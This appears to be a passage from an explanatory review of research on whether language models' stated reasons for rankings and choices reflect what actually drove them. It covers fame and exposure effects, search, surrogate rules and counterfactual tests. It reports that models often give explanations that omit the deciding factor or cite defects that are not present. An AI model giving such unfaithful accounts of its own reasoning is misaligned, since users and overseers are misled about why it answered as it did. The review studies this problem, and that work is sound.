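Among the small open models, however, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two others lost no accuracy on the same questions when the wrong answers were famous, and Gemma-2-9b did slightly better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a globally famous name can be easier to rule out when it has little to do with the question. Fame may therefore help a name mainly when the name is already a plausible candidate, as every company on a list of technology giants is.

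None of these studies repeats the balanced design on a current commercial model. Fame probably has some influence on the rankings today's assistants give, as does order in close calls, but the evidence doesn't establish how large either effect is.

### How often a name appears in the training text

Page views are a proxy for training exposure, which is how often a name appears in the text a model was trained on. Training exposure is the more direct measure because models are trained on the text of a page, not on its visitor count. For most models, nobody outside the company can count it. The OLMo models are an exception because their developers publish all of the training text.

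Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of the training text and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, works of art and products. For each of these five types, they kept the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned names in their sample, 2,000 in all. They also collected Wikipedia page views for each name up to the end of 2024, when the training text ends.

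They asked two OLMo models about popularity in two ways. In one, the model scored a name from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two names, and the researchers turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives every name i a strength s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

They then found the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. This method is useful for recovering a ranking from a model's pairwise answers.

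The researchers compared the results with training exposure using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Correlation with training exposure | All names | Rarest names | Most frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Pairwise choices, 7-billion-parameter OLMo | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
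| Pairwise choices, 32-billion-parameter OLMo | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations across all names are high partly because the sample consists of very famous and very obscure names, which almost any measure of fame would separate. Within each group, the correlations are considerably lower. For the most frequently mentioned organisations, the group closest to a list of technology giants, the correlation between exposure and the larger model's choices was 0.427. Exposure would therefore predict fairly well which companies make the top ten, but less well their order within it.

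Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations don't quite show this, because they all involve exposure and none compares the models' judgements with page views. The larger model's choices may correlate with page views just as strongly. The researchers also asked explicitly about popularity, and a model's answers about importance may depend on other things. Despite the "explains" in the title, the link remains a correlation, because nobody changed the training text and trained the model again.

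Still, the mechanism is plausible, since training adjusts the weights to predict text, and a name that appears often gets more of that adjustment. The tendency to favour such names was also stronger in the larger of the two models, so this comparison gives no sign that it disappears with scale.

### Why "search volume" may be a name for familiarity

Companies that people write about a lot are also ones they search for a lot. A model that ranks by something like familiarity will therefore produce lists that resemble a ranking by search volume, even if it has no access to search data.

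Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, measured how close the resemblance is in commercial models. They asked six of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. Web search was off. They repeated each request 40 times per model, which gave 1,200 lists, and scored each brand by its mean reciprocal rank:

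MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/r(j)

where r(j) is the brand's place in list j, and a list that omits the brand counts as zero. A brand that always comes first scores 1, and one that always comes third scores 0.33.

Across 82 brands, Google search interest correlated with this score at 0.63 (after transformations to limit the effect of outliers). It was also the strongest predictor when the researchers considered it alongside news coverage, advertising, Wikipedia views and online conversation. But the models could not look up search figures. If one had given "by search volume" as its explanation, that would have fitted the data fairly well, but it could not have been how the model produced the list.

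Malthouse and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the five measures overlap so much that the order of their importance is uncertain. Fame also does not fully explain which brands the models listed. Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets, both established American brands, never appeared in the lists, while the models favoured premium names such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx. When the researchers added phrases from the two missing brands' marketing to the request, without naming the brands, Craftsman appeared in 81% of lists and L.L.Bean in 88%. So the models had learned about both brands, but whether they used that knowledge depended on the wording of the request.

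A company's size can also seem to explain its ranking. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 business questions to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both without search, and to Perplexity, which always searches. The frequency with which the three systems named a company correlated at 0.635 with its size within its industry, measured mostly by revenue. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company in this field, treats the correlation as descriptive, and the estimates for three of the five industries were imprecise. Among the ten consulting firms, McKinsey was named second most often but was only the sixth largest.

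The correlations with search interest and with size are almost the same, though they come from different companies and different scores. A model could have given "revenue" or "search volume" as the reason for its ranking, and a reader who checked would have found partial support for either.

### When the assistant searches the web

Search lets current figures affect a ranking. Their effect depends on which pages the assistant retrieves, how heavily the model weighs those pages against what it learned in training, and whether it already had candidates before it searched.

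In *Navigating the Shift*, a peer-reviewed workshop paper from 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 ranking requests, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", to Google and to four assistants with web access. The websites the assistants cited had little overlap with Google's first ten results, averaging from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. In a separate set of 300 questions about consumer electronics, 65% of Claude's citations were to independent media and review sites and 1% were to social platforms, compared with 41% and 34% of Google's results. An assistant's ranking of gadgets may therefore depend heavily on reviewers' opinions, which an explanation such as "by sales" or "by popularity" would leave out.

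The Toronto researchers also tested whether retrieved pages affect the ranking, using only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They gave it a question with excerpts from web pages and recorded its ranking. Then they either shuffled the excerpts or swapped two names throughout them, and asked again. They did this for well-known items, such as family cars, and for obscure ones, such as family-law firms in Toronto.

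Shuffling moved each well-known item by 2.3 places on average and each obscure item by 4.15. Swapping names moved them by 2.6 and 4.63 places respectively. The team concludes that rankings of famous things come mainly from training and rankings of obscure things from the retrieved pages. The contrast between the groups supports that, but calling the famous group "highly stable" after shuffling is generous. Two unrelated orders of ten items differ by only 3.3 places per item on average, so if these lists had about ten entries, 2.3 is a large shift. The swap result is also hard to interpret, because exchanging two names in a list of ten would by itself move the average by less than one place. Most of the 2.6 must therefore reflect general instability rather than the model following the altered text.

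On average, 16% of the entries in GPT-4o's rankings appeared in none of the excerpts it had received. For questions about SUVs, the figure was 6% for Toyota, 58% for Cadillac and 73% for Infiniti. The entries missing from the excerpts must have come from the model's weights, even though its answers included links.

Żatuchin's comparison also indicates that retrieval changes the answer. The most-named company in answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered from memory, matched more often between those two than between either of them and Perplexity, which uses retrieval. Even so, all three systems named the same company most often on 57% of questions in February 2026 and 61% in September.

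#### Whether the names come before the search

The remaining evidence comes from marketing consultants and the trade press that covers them. None of it has been peer-reviewed, and most of the people who produced it sell services to companies that want chatbots to recommend them.

In *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, Mohanadasan read the search queries ChatGPT wrote during his own conversations in July 2026, which users can find in the data their browser downloads. When he asked for the best AI note-taking app without naming any products, ChatGPT's first search query already included Granola, Notion AI, Otter and four others. The same thing happened in 21 of 27 conversations. Because ChatGPT had not yet received any search results, the names presumably came from the model's weights, or possibly from what the service knew about him.

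He also found that 69% of the brands in ChatGPT's own queries appeared in the final answer, compared with 2% of those that appeared only in the retrieved pages. All of these findings come from one account in Dubai, and the comparison mixes early and late turns of a conversation. The trade publication PPC Land reported that he changed the article's title a week later because further tests showed that brands absent from the queries could still appear in the answer and even be the one recommended.

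Search Engine Land's *AI models favor familiar brands in search* summarises a larger study by the firm geoSurge, which covered 3,960 responses to 66 buyers' questions. Models searched for a brand 55.7% of the time if they already named it readily from memory, and 17.4% of the time if they didn't. But only 31% of the searches named a company, so much of the searching was open-ended. The study shows a relationship between memory and searching, but geoSurge doesn't claim that one causes the other.

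The strongest evidence against a fixed shortlist comes from Jeff Oxford, who runs the marketing firm Visibility Labs. According to Search Engine Land's *80% of ChatGPT product recommendations change when search is enabled*, he gave ChatGPT 1,000 requests for product recommendations, ten times each with search on and ten times with it off. Only 19.8% of the products it named without search also appeared with search. Even among products it named in all ten runs without search, the share was 15.8%.

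Oxford counted products while Mohanadasan mostly counted brands, which may explain some of the disagreement. If a model recalls that Roborock makes robot vacuums and then finds this year's Roborock on the web, Mohanadasan would count that as continuity and Oxford would count it as a change. The brand-level results are more relevant to a ranking of companies, but the evidence for them is thinner.

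A user can look at the search queries in a particular conversation, as Mohanadasan did. If the assistant searched for "TSMC market cap" and did the same for nine other companies, it picked the companies before looking up their values, so "by market capitalisation" can explain at most the order it put them in. If it searched for a list of the largest technology companies by market value and copied the order, the explanation may be true of both the choice of companies and their order.

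## Testing whether market capitalisation or search volume produced the order

When an assistant ranks companies from memory, it leaves no search queries to read, but the user can still compare the list with tables of market values and search volumes. This comparison reveals little about which measure produced the order, as a small invented example shows.

### Five firms and two criteria

Suppose a model ranks five firms by importance in the order B, A, D, C, E, and says that it went by market capitalisation.

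| Firm | Market capitalisation | Rank | Search index | Rank | Average of the two ranks | Model's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 700 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 500 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| D | 300 | 4 | 70 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 100 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When no firms tie, Spearman's rank correlation between a criterion and the model's order is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

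where n is the number of firms and d is the gap between a firm's place in the model's list and its place under the criterion. Under market capitalisation, A, B, C and D are each one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Under search volume, only A and D are one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

With only five firms in the list, correlations as high as these two can arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, eight correlate at 0.8 or more with any given criterion, so a random order would reach that level one time in fifteen.

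Search volume's lead over market capitalisation is also fragile. Five firms make ten pairs, and the two criteria disagree only on A and B, A and D, and C and D. The model put B above A and D above C, as search volume implies, and A above D, as market capitalisation implies. So search volume leads by only two pairs to one. If the model had listed C before D, market capitalisation would have scored 0.9 and search volume 0.7.

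The average of the two ranks reproduces the model's order exactly, but so does any weighted average that gives market capitalisation between 25% and 67% of the weight. The match therefore doesn't show that the model weighted the two criteria equally.

The model may also have used neither market capitalisation nor search volume. If its training text mentioned B most often, then A, D, C and E, a model that ranked firms purely by familiarity would give the same order. This is realistic, because Mozafari and colleagues found that models' judgements of popularity tend to follow training exposure. Many rules can fit the same list perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't show which one the model used.

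A longer list helps only if it includes firms that would rank differently under the two criteria, such as valuable companies that few people look up. Even then, search volume is hard to distinguish from familiarity, because the two tend to rise together. To separate the criteria, an investigator has to change something and ask again.

### Tests that can decide between the criteria

Each of these tests needs a fresh conversation, because otherwise the model's earlier list is in the context and can influence the new one.

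#### Repeating the question

An investigator should first find out how much the order varies when she repeats the original question. She might ask it 50 times and count how often each firm ranks above each of the others. If B ranks above A in 48 runs, the model has a stable preference that needs explaining. If B ranks above A in only 27, their order in any one list is close to a coin toss, and no criterion explains it. She also needs this baseline to tell a real effect from chance in the other tests.

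#### Asking for the model's own figures

The model may have learned market values that differ from those in the table, so the investigator can ask it separately for each firm's market capitalisation. If it gives 650 for A and 700 for B, putting B first is consistent with "by market capitalisation". If it reliably gives 900 for A and 700 for B, its order for that pair contradicts its explanation.

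If all the figures fit the order, the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. But the model may still not have used the figures, since Lehmann and colleagues found that models often make choices that contradict numbers they can supply. The user can ask for search volumes in the same way. If the model's answers vary widely from run to run, it is unlikely to have sorted the firms by search volume.

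#### Swapping figures between names

The investigator can put both columns of figures in the prompt, ask for a ranking, then exchange two firms' market values and ask again. Suppose that the letters stand for real firms the model knows, and that she exchanges the values of C and E, so that C is worth 100 and E is worth 500. The rival explanations now predict different results:

| If the model ranks by | Before the swap | After the swap |
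|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, E, D, C |
| Search index | B, D, A, C, E | B, D, A, C, E |
| The average of the two ranks | B, A, D, C, E | B, A, D, E, C |
| Familiarity with the names | B, A, D, C, E | B, A, D, C, E |

Before the swap, the average and familiarity gave identical lists, so comparing lists with tables could not tell them apart. After the swap, they give different lists. If E rises, market value affects the ranking, and the size of the rise suggests how much weight it has. If the ranking doesn't change, she can also swap the two firms' search figures to find out whether those matter.

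Column headings can affect a model's answer as much as the numbers under them. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, numerical prediction tasks with the variable names swapped. The predictions moved in the direction the names implied in 2,302 of 2,500 combinations of model and task. Swapping the headings "market capitalisation" and "search index" while leaving the numbers unchanged is therefore a useful further test. If the ranking changes, the model is responding to what the figures are called, and not only to their size or place in the table.

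#### Hiding the names

Replacing the companies' names with labels such as "Firm 1" shows whether the names affect the ranking. If the order stays the same, the figures are enough to produce it. If the order changes by more than the usual noise, something the model associates with the names contributed to the original order.

Chu and Hou (2026) measured the effect of brand names in *Incumbent Advantage*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head comparisons where the invented brand had clearly better figures, the models chose it about 97% of the time.

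The effect of a name depends on how close the figures are. Chu and Hou estimate that the invented brand needed a lead of only 0.075 stars to win half the time. That is an average across models, which differed widely. At the smallest rating lead they tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

Over 14,395 trials, the products' figures explained 82.4% of the variation in ranking, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Those shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the figures, so names could still matter between close rivals. An investigator who hides the names of firms with very different market values may see no change in the ranking, even if a name would decide whether TSMC came eighth or ninth.

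Hiding names also works only if the model can't guess them. A chip designer worth several trillion dollars is easy to recognise. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a procedure that masks identifying details in text about companies, then tests whether the company can still be identified. If it can, the text is paraphrased and tested again. The instructions also remove every number, but the investigator needs numbers in the text to see what the model does with them. She can use percentiles instead, which keep the firms in order but hide the amounts.

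#### Reversing the listing

If the prompt lists the firms, the investigator can run it again with the list reversed. If a firm keeps the same rank both times, its position in the list did not produce that rank.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) classified OLMo-2 32B's choices at different points in its training by reversing the order of each pair. When the model compared people's birth years early in training, it picked whichever person came second for 72.5% of pairs. Later in training, when it compared films' box-office takings, it picked whichever film came first for 42.3% of pairs, the right film both times for 43.2% and the wrong film both times for 14.2%. Position can't explain picking the wrong film both times, which suggests that something about the names influenced the choice, such as how often they appear in the training text.

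These percentages come from snapshots of an unfinished model, so they are weak evidence of how strongly order affects a current assistant, but the method works on any model.

### Supplied figures and recalled figures

Swapping figures, hiding names and reversing the list all require a list or table in the prompt, and ordering companies listed in a prompt is a different computation from ranking them from memory. If E rises after the swap, the investigator has learned that market value affects the ranking when the prompt supplies it, but not that it affected the original ranking.

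A swap that leaves the ranking unchanged is ambiguous too. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines conflicts between what models learned in training and market data in the prompt. Most of the models preferred the shares of large companies, and they often stuck to their initial judgement when the prompt gave evidence against it. If a prompt states that TSMC is worth $3 billion, a model may leave it in ninth place because the figure contradicts what it learned about TSMC, even if market value is the criterion behind the ranking.

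When a model ranks firms from memory, an investigator without access to its internals can repeat the question and ask the model for its own figures, doing both for many firms that market capitalisation and search volume would rank differently. The results can refute an explanation or make it more likely than its rivals. But she can only compare the model's answers with each other, because she can't change the market value it recalls while leaving everything else the same.

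### Fitting a rule to many answers

When a model has ranked many items, a researcher can fit a surrogate rule to its answers. For the five firms, the rule might be

score(i) = w₁ × capitalisation rank(i) + w₂ × search rank(i)

with the lowest score coming first. A computer then searches for the weights w₁ and w₂ that best reproduce the model's rankings. One list of five firms leaves the weights wide open, as the range from 25% to 67% showed. More lists narrow them down, provided that the criteria vary independently. If valuable firms are always much-searched firms, the computer can shift weight from one criterion to the other and fit the lists equally well.

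Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, avoided this problem by inventing the cases. They created 1,000 investors whose age, income and savings were almost uncorrelated (correlations below 0.07 for each pair), and asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to build a portfolio for each investor. They fitted rules that predicted how much the model put into each type of investment. For most of the models, the investor's self-reported tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. The weight was spread more evenly for the full-size GPT-5.4.

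Ross and Lo also report R² for each rule, which is the share of the variation in the model's answers that the rule reproduces. For GPT-4o's allocation to equities, R² was 0.88. They warn against reading much into the weights when R² is low, because the rule does not capture what the model does. A criterion with most of the weight in such a rule may have little to do with the model's answers.

The rules also changed when the models had to search the web first. GPT-4o's weight became much less concentrated on a few features when deciding how much cash to hold, but slightly more concentrated when deciding on equities. A rule fitted with search off may therefore be inaccurate for the same assistant with search on.

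### The 2026 audit of stock rankings

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Language-Model Stock Rankings to Testable Economic Rules*, combined most of these tests on recent models. They asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and the newer GPT-6 Astra to score Chinese stocks by expected performance over the next month, then sorted the stocks by score. The models had no web search or other tools.

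The prompt gave nine characteristics of each stock, all as percentiles. Three compared the stock's price with the company's book value, earnings and dividends. Two measured its price rise over the past year and half-year, leaving out the latest month, and another measured how badly it had done in that month. The last three were low volatility, small size and low turnover. Size meant market capitalisation, reversed so that a higher number meant a smaller company. Random labels such as A047 replaced the companies' names, so the models could not simply favour a familiar company, and the audit concerns only the supplied figures.

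The main tests used the SSE 50, an index of about 50 large companies on the Shanghai exchange. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the nine characteristics to each model's rankings for 60 months up to November 2019. They then kept the weights fixed and compared the formula's rankings with the model's over the next 72 months. They fixed the weights because a formula with nine adjustable weights can fit past rankings partly by chance, and a formula that fits only by chance will predict new rankings badly.

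The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of runs on identical input, and between each model's rankings and three kinds of rule:

| Model | Repeated runs | One characteristic | Plain average of all nine | Frozen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.892 | 0.774 | 0.827 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.966 | 0.809 | 0.909 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.971 | 0.749 | 0.947 | 0.975 |
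| GPT-6 Astra | 0.991 | 0.695 | 0.894 | 0.984 |

The frozen rules correlate with the models' rankings at 0.923 to 0.984, about as closely as the models' repeated runs correlate with each other. Luna's rule matches Luna's rankings better than one Luna run matches another, which is possible because the rule leaves out the random variation between runs.

The plain average, which has no fitted weights, still reaches correlations of 0.827 to 0.947. For Sol, fitting the weights adds less than 0.03. Much of the agreement therefore arises because the models tend to prefer stocks that score highly on most of the nine characteristics, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence that the fitted weights are right.

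The single-characteristic results are the most relevant to the explanation "by market capitalisation". The researchers picked the characteristic that did best on the earlier data, and it correlated with the models' rankings at about 0.7 to 0.8 in the later months. If a model had named that characteristic as its only criterion, a user who checked would have found a fairly good match, but the explanation would have left out most of what the model used.

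The rules also worked without refitting on two larger groups of stocks, the CSI 300 and CSI 500, with correlations from 0.795 to 0.985. The weakest correlation was for Luna on the CSI 500, where it fell to about 0.5 in 2020, so a rule that describes a model well on average can fail for a particular year.

#### What happened when the inputs changed

Wu and colleagues then altered the inputs and checked whether the frozen rules predicted how the rankings would change. In one set of tests, they removed a group of characteristics by setting all its values to 0.5. In all twelve combinations of model and group, the rule predicted the changes better than a forecast of no change. Judging from their figures, the rule's error was between about a quarter and nine-tenths smaller than that forecast's.

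For every model, removing low volatility, small size and low turnover together changed the rankings less than removing either of the other two groups. Market capitalisation therefore probably had a modest influence, although the researchers did not remove it alone.

A finer test raised or lowered one characteristic by 0.2 for eight stocks at a time. In every case, the rules again had a smaller error than the forecast of no change, but only by 5.6% to 55.7%.

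The rules did badly at predicting which stocks would enter or leave the top ten. Wu and colleagues divided the number of entries and exits that were both predicted and real by the number that were predicted, real or both. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.125, where 1 is perfect. The changes were small, so few stocks entered or left the top ten, and chance may account for many that did. When the researchers removed whole groups of characteristics, the scores rose to between about 0.1 and 0.7. Still, a user who asks why TSMC is ninth is asking about one company near a boundary, where these rules are least reliable.

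Changing the order of the stocks in the prompt had little effect beyond the usual variation between runs. The effect was much larger when the researchers hid the meaning of the columns, replacing the names of the characteristics with F1 to F9 and removing the definitions and the request to use economic judgement. The frozen rules predicted no change, since the numbers were the same.

Astra's rankings changed more than after any removal of data. The average squared change in a stock's percentile was 0.101, compared with 0.0015 between ordinary repeated runs and about 0.167 expected between two unrelated rankings. The other three models changed less, but still more than usual. Each model answered only once per month in this version, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but Astra's change is far too large to be noise.

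Astra is also the model whose rankings the frozen rule matched most closely. The rule's weights describe how Astra uses these nine columns when they have their proper names, but leave out whatever Astra has learned about value, momentum and risk that leads it to use them that way.

#### What a fitted rule is evidence of

A surrogate rule describes a model's behaviour. If it predicts new rankings and how rankings change when the inputs are altered, a researcher has good evidence about which inputs drive the ranking and roughly how much. Wu and colleagues state that their study does not identify an internal reasoning mechanism.

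The audit also does not test whether the models can explain their rankings, because the researchers told each model to return a score for every stock and "no commentary". Ross and Lo did collect a rationale with each portfolio. They had other models judge samples of these rationales for qualities such as depth and specificity, but did not check them against the fitted rules.

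## Experiments that compare stated reasons with what moved the choice

Researchers can use a fitted rule to check a stated reason, but only if they collect both from the same model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) did this for choices between two options.

### Naming the attribute that mattered most

In the experiment, models chose between two invented drugs, policies or software tools. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. Drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the one that would do more for patients over five years. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model replied with a letter and the attribute it called most important, such as "A. Safety."

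The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each run once with little or no reasoning and once with more. For every model, setting and theme, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ b(f) × d(f)

Here p is the probability of choosing A, d(f) is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute f (negative if B is better), and b(f) is that attribute's weight.

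Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.3 for adherence, and b₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on adherence, drug B is one level better on safety, and they tie on durability. Efficacy contributes +1.0, adherence +0.6 and safety −0.8, which add up to 0.8, so the model should choose A about 69% of the time. Efficacy contributes most towards A, so it is the fitted driver. If the model chose A and named adherence as its reason, its answer would count as a mismatch.

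On 100 new problems per theme, the formulas predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. But the attribute the model named matched the fitted driver only 61.0% of the time.

In one respect, the 61% match rate understates how well the models explained their choices. Freedman and Toni identified the driver from the option their formula predicted, but the model picked the other option in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, a model that gave a good reason for its actual choice would almost certainly not have named that driver. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate for those choices was about three-quarters.

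However, guessing would also do fairly well, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of these at random would identify the driver in 60% to 70% of the correctly predicted choices, if the levels were drawn evenly. The average model did only modestly better. Results also varied widely. GPT-5-mini with more reasoning matched the driver 85.2% of the time on policies, while GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning matched it 36.8% of the time on software.

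The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute. When the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry or label border thickness, the models named the replacement in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. This rules out purely random answers, but it's a weak test of faithfulness, because an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful would also avoid citing a drug's label as the reason for choosing it.

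The better evidence comes from 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the fitted driver. Here the researchers took the driver from the option the model had chosen. They removed one attribute from both options and asked again. The choice changed 59.2% of the time when they removed the fitted driver and 36.0% of the time when they removed the named attribute. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the rates were 59.6% and 30.6%. So in these cases the fitted driver was usually a better guide to what mattered most than the attribute the model named. The named attribute may still have had some influence. But some of the changes seen when it was removed or set to medium were probably noise, because across the whole experiment two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time when the order or the random draw changed.

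The model most often named something other than the fitted driver in close calls. It did so 42.0% of the time when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, and 11.0% of the time when they were furthest apart, although some of the latter cases must have been easy because only one attribute favoured the choice. A question about why TSMC came ninth and not eighth probably concerns a close call.

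Three different formulas gave the same driver in 93% to 96% of cases, so the result doesn't depend much on the formula. The result also held in a test with six attributes, where two of the models chose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital. But all the problems were synthetic, with every attribute stated in the prompt, and none of the four models was a leading one even when the study appeared.

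### General principles and particular choices

A user could avoid after-the-fact explanations by asking the model in advance what makes a company important. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether a model's general principles predict its particular choices. They wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, then gave the same models concrete choices in separate conversations, varying one factor at a time.

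They measured the gap as

D = |P(principle | concrete case) − P(principle | general question)|

where each P is the share of answers that follow the principle. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. Asked to choose as "Peter", it chose a very attractive woman over a richer woman of average looks. Asked to choose as "Kate" between two men with the same looks and incomes as the women, it chose the richer man. When asked why, it talked about compatibility and long-term stability and never mentioned gender, the factor the researchers had changed.

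The averages are hard to interpret because some of the general questions do not ask for the model's own principle. A model can answer that most people value looks and still choose differently when answering as Kate. Similarly, GPT agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable but declined to swerve a car into two people to save five, a trade it had never endorsed. The Peter and Kate example is more useful as a warning about explanations than as evidence of how often they fail, because the researchers do not report how many justifications left out the factor that mattered.

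Mayne and colleagues found a similar case in a newer model. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

The evidence does not show that models routinely hide the influence of gender or race. In the same study, models predicted people's incomes from census records, and their explanations were no more likely to mislead when the altered feature was sex or race than when it was another feature. The explanations misled more often when researchers changed education or occupation, so in this task the models seem to have difficulty describing how the relevant factors combine.

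### Supplying the fact that was missing

A model may justify a company's low rank by naming something the company lacks, such as TSMC's lack of consumer products as a reason to place it below Apple. Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* by supplying the missing fact and asking again.

Each question came with four or six candidates and a short profile of each. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It chose the right title from a list of six, then said it had ruled out another film because "the profile does not mention the director's death". When Rastogi added a false sentence to that film's profile saying that its director died in 2010, the model chose that film instead. When he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original answer.

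He also added both sentences to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned, to test whether an edit has more effect in some places than in others. The models always produced their most likely token, so they gave the same answer whenever the prompt was unchanged. He asked the second question in a new conversation each time, so the model could not see the reason it had given earlier.

In the first run, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question, the missing fact drew the model to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Only one of the two sentences had this effect in 32 questions, the missing fact in 25 and the irrelevant sentence in 7. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the difference remains statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons.

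That is some evidence that the stated reasons matter, but in roughly 350 of the run's approximately 380 usable questions, the two sentences led to the same outcome. The reasons may still have been true in those cases, because a candidate can lack one thing and be unsuitable for several other reasons. Even so, the result shows that a user who fixes the stated defect should not expect the answer to change.

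The effect did not clearly replicate. With three other models, the odds ratio was 1.67, based on 10 questions against 6, which could easily be due to chance. That run was too small to rule out an effect as large as the first, and all three models came from or were built on the Qwen family. When the original models had six candidates to choose from, the ratio was 2.13, which was not statistically significant after the correction either.

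Rastogi's strongest result does not depend on what the added sentence said. In the run with six candidates, adding the same irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile drew the model more toward the rejected candidate than the unmentioned one in 36 questions, while the reverse happened in 9. The rejected candidate is often the runner-up, so a small change to its profile may be enough to put it first. Anyone who sees TSMC rise after adding a fact to its description should therefore also test an irrelevant fact in its place.

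The missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentence. Among the third of questions where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio in the first run fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The number of significant results also depended on how his program parsed the answers. In 17.1% of the responses he could check, an early version recorded the wrong candidate, the one the model had just rejected. That version would have produced six significant results, while the corrected one produced four.

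Before any experiment began, about 32% of the models' specific rejections cited a defect that the profile did not have, such as a missing date that was in the text. The figure seems to come from a pilot with three small models and 40 questions, so the exact rate is uncertain. In the same pilot, models explained a rejection by naming a specific defect 20.8% of the time without being asked for a reason and 72.5% of the time when asked. Accuracy on the questions stayed the same.

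A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the profile. If a model ranks TSMC from memory and says the company lacks something, the reader has no profile to check.

### Asking what would change the answer

A user can also ask the model what would have to be different for TSMC to come third. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested answers to questions like this in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. A model first classified a film review as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. It then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. The researchers gave it the edited text as a new question and recorded whether its answer changed.

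The experiments used four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer 4.2% of the time and the largest 89.3%. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose from 12.4% to 87.3%. Across both tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Success rates rose by an average of 12 points with each doubling of model size, but Llama's gains levelled off after 8 billion parameters. When the researchers simply asked for an edit to a review, its success rate went from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, and then only to 82% at 70 billion. Extrapolating the average gain to today's largest models would therefore be a mistake.

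The researchers call success on this test faithfulness, but a model can pass it without using any information about itself. If a review calls a film dull and predictable, replacing those words with "engaging" and "enjoyable" would lead almost any competent reader to call the review positive. Larger models may succeed more often because they understand the task better. To separate that explanation from self-knowledge, the researchers would have needed to compare each model's edits with edits another model wrote for it, but they reported no such comparison.

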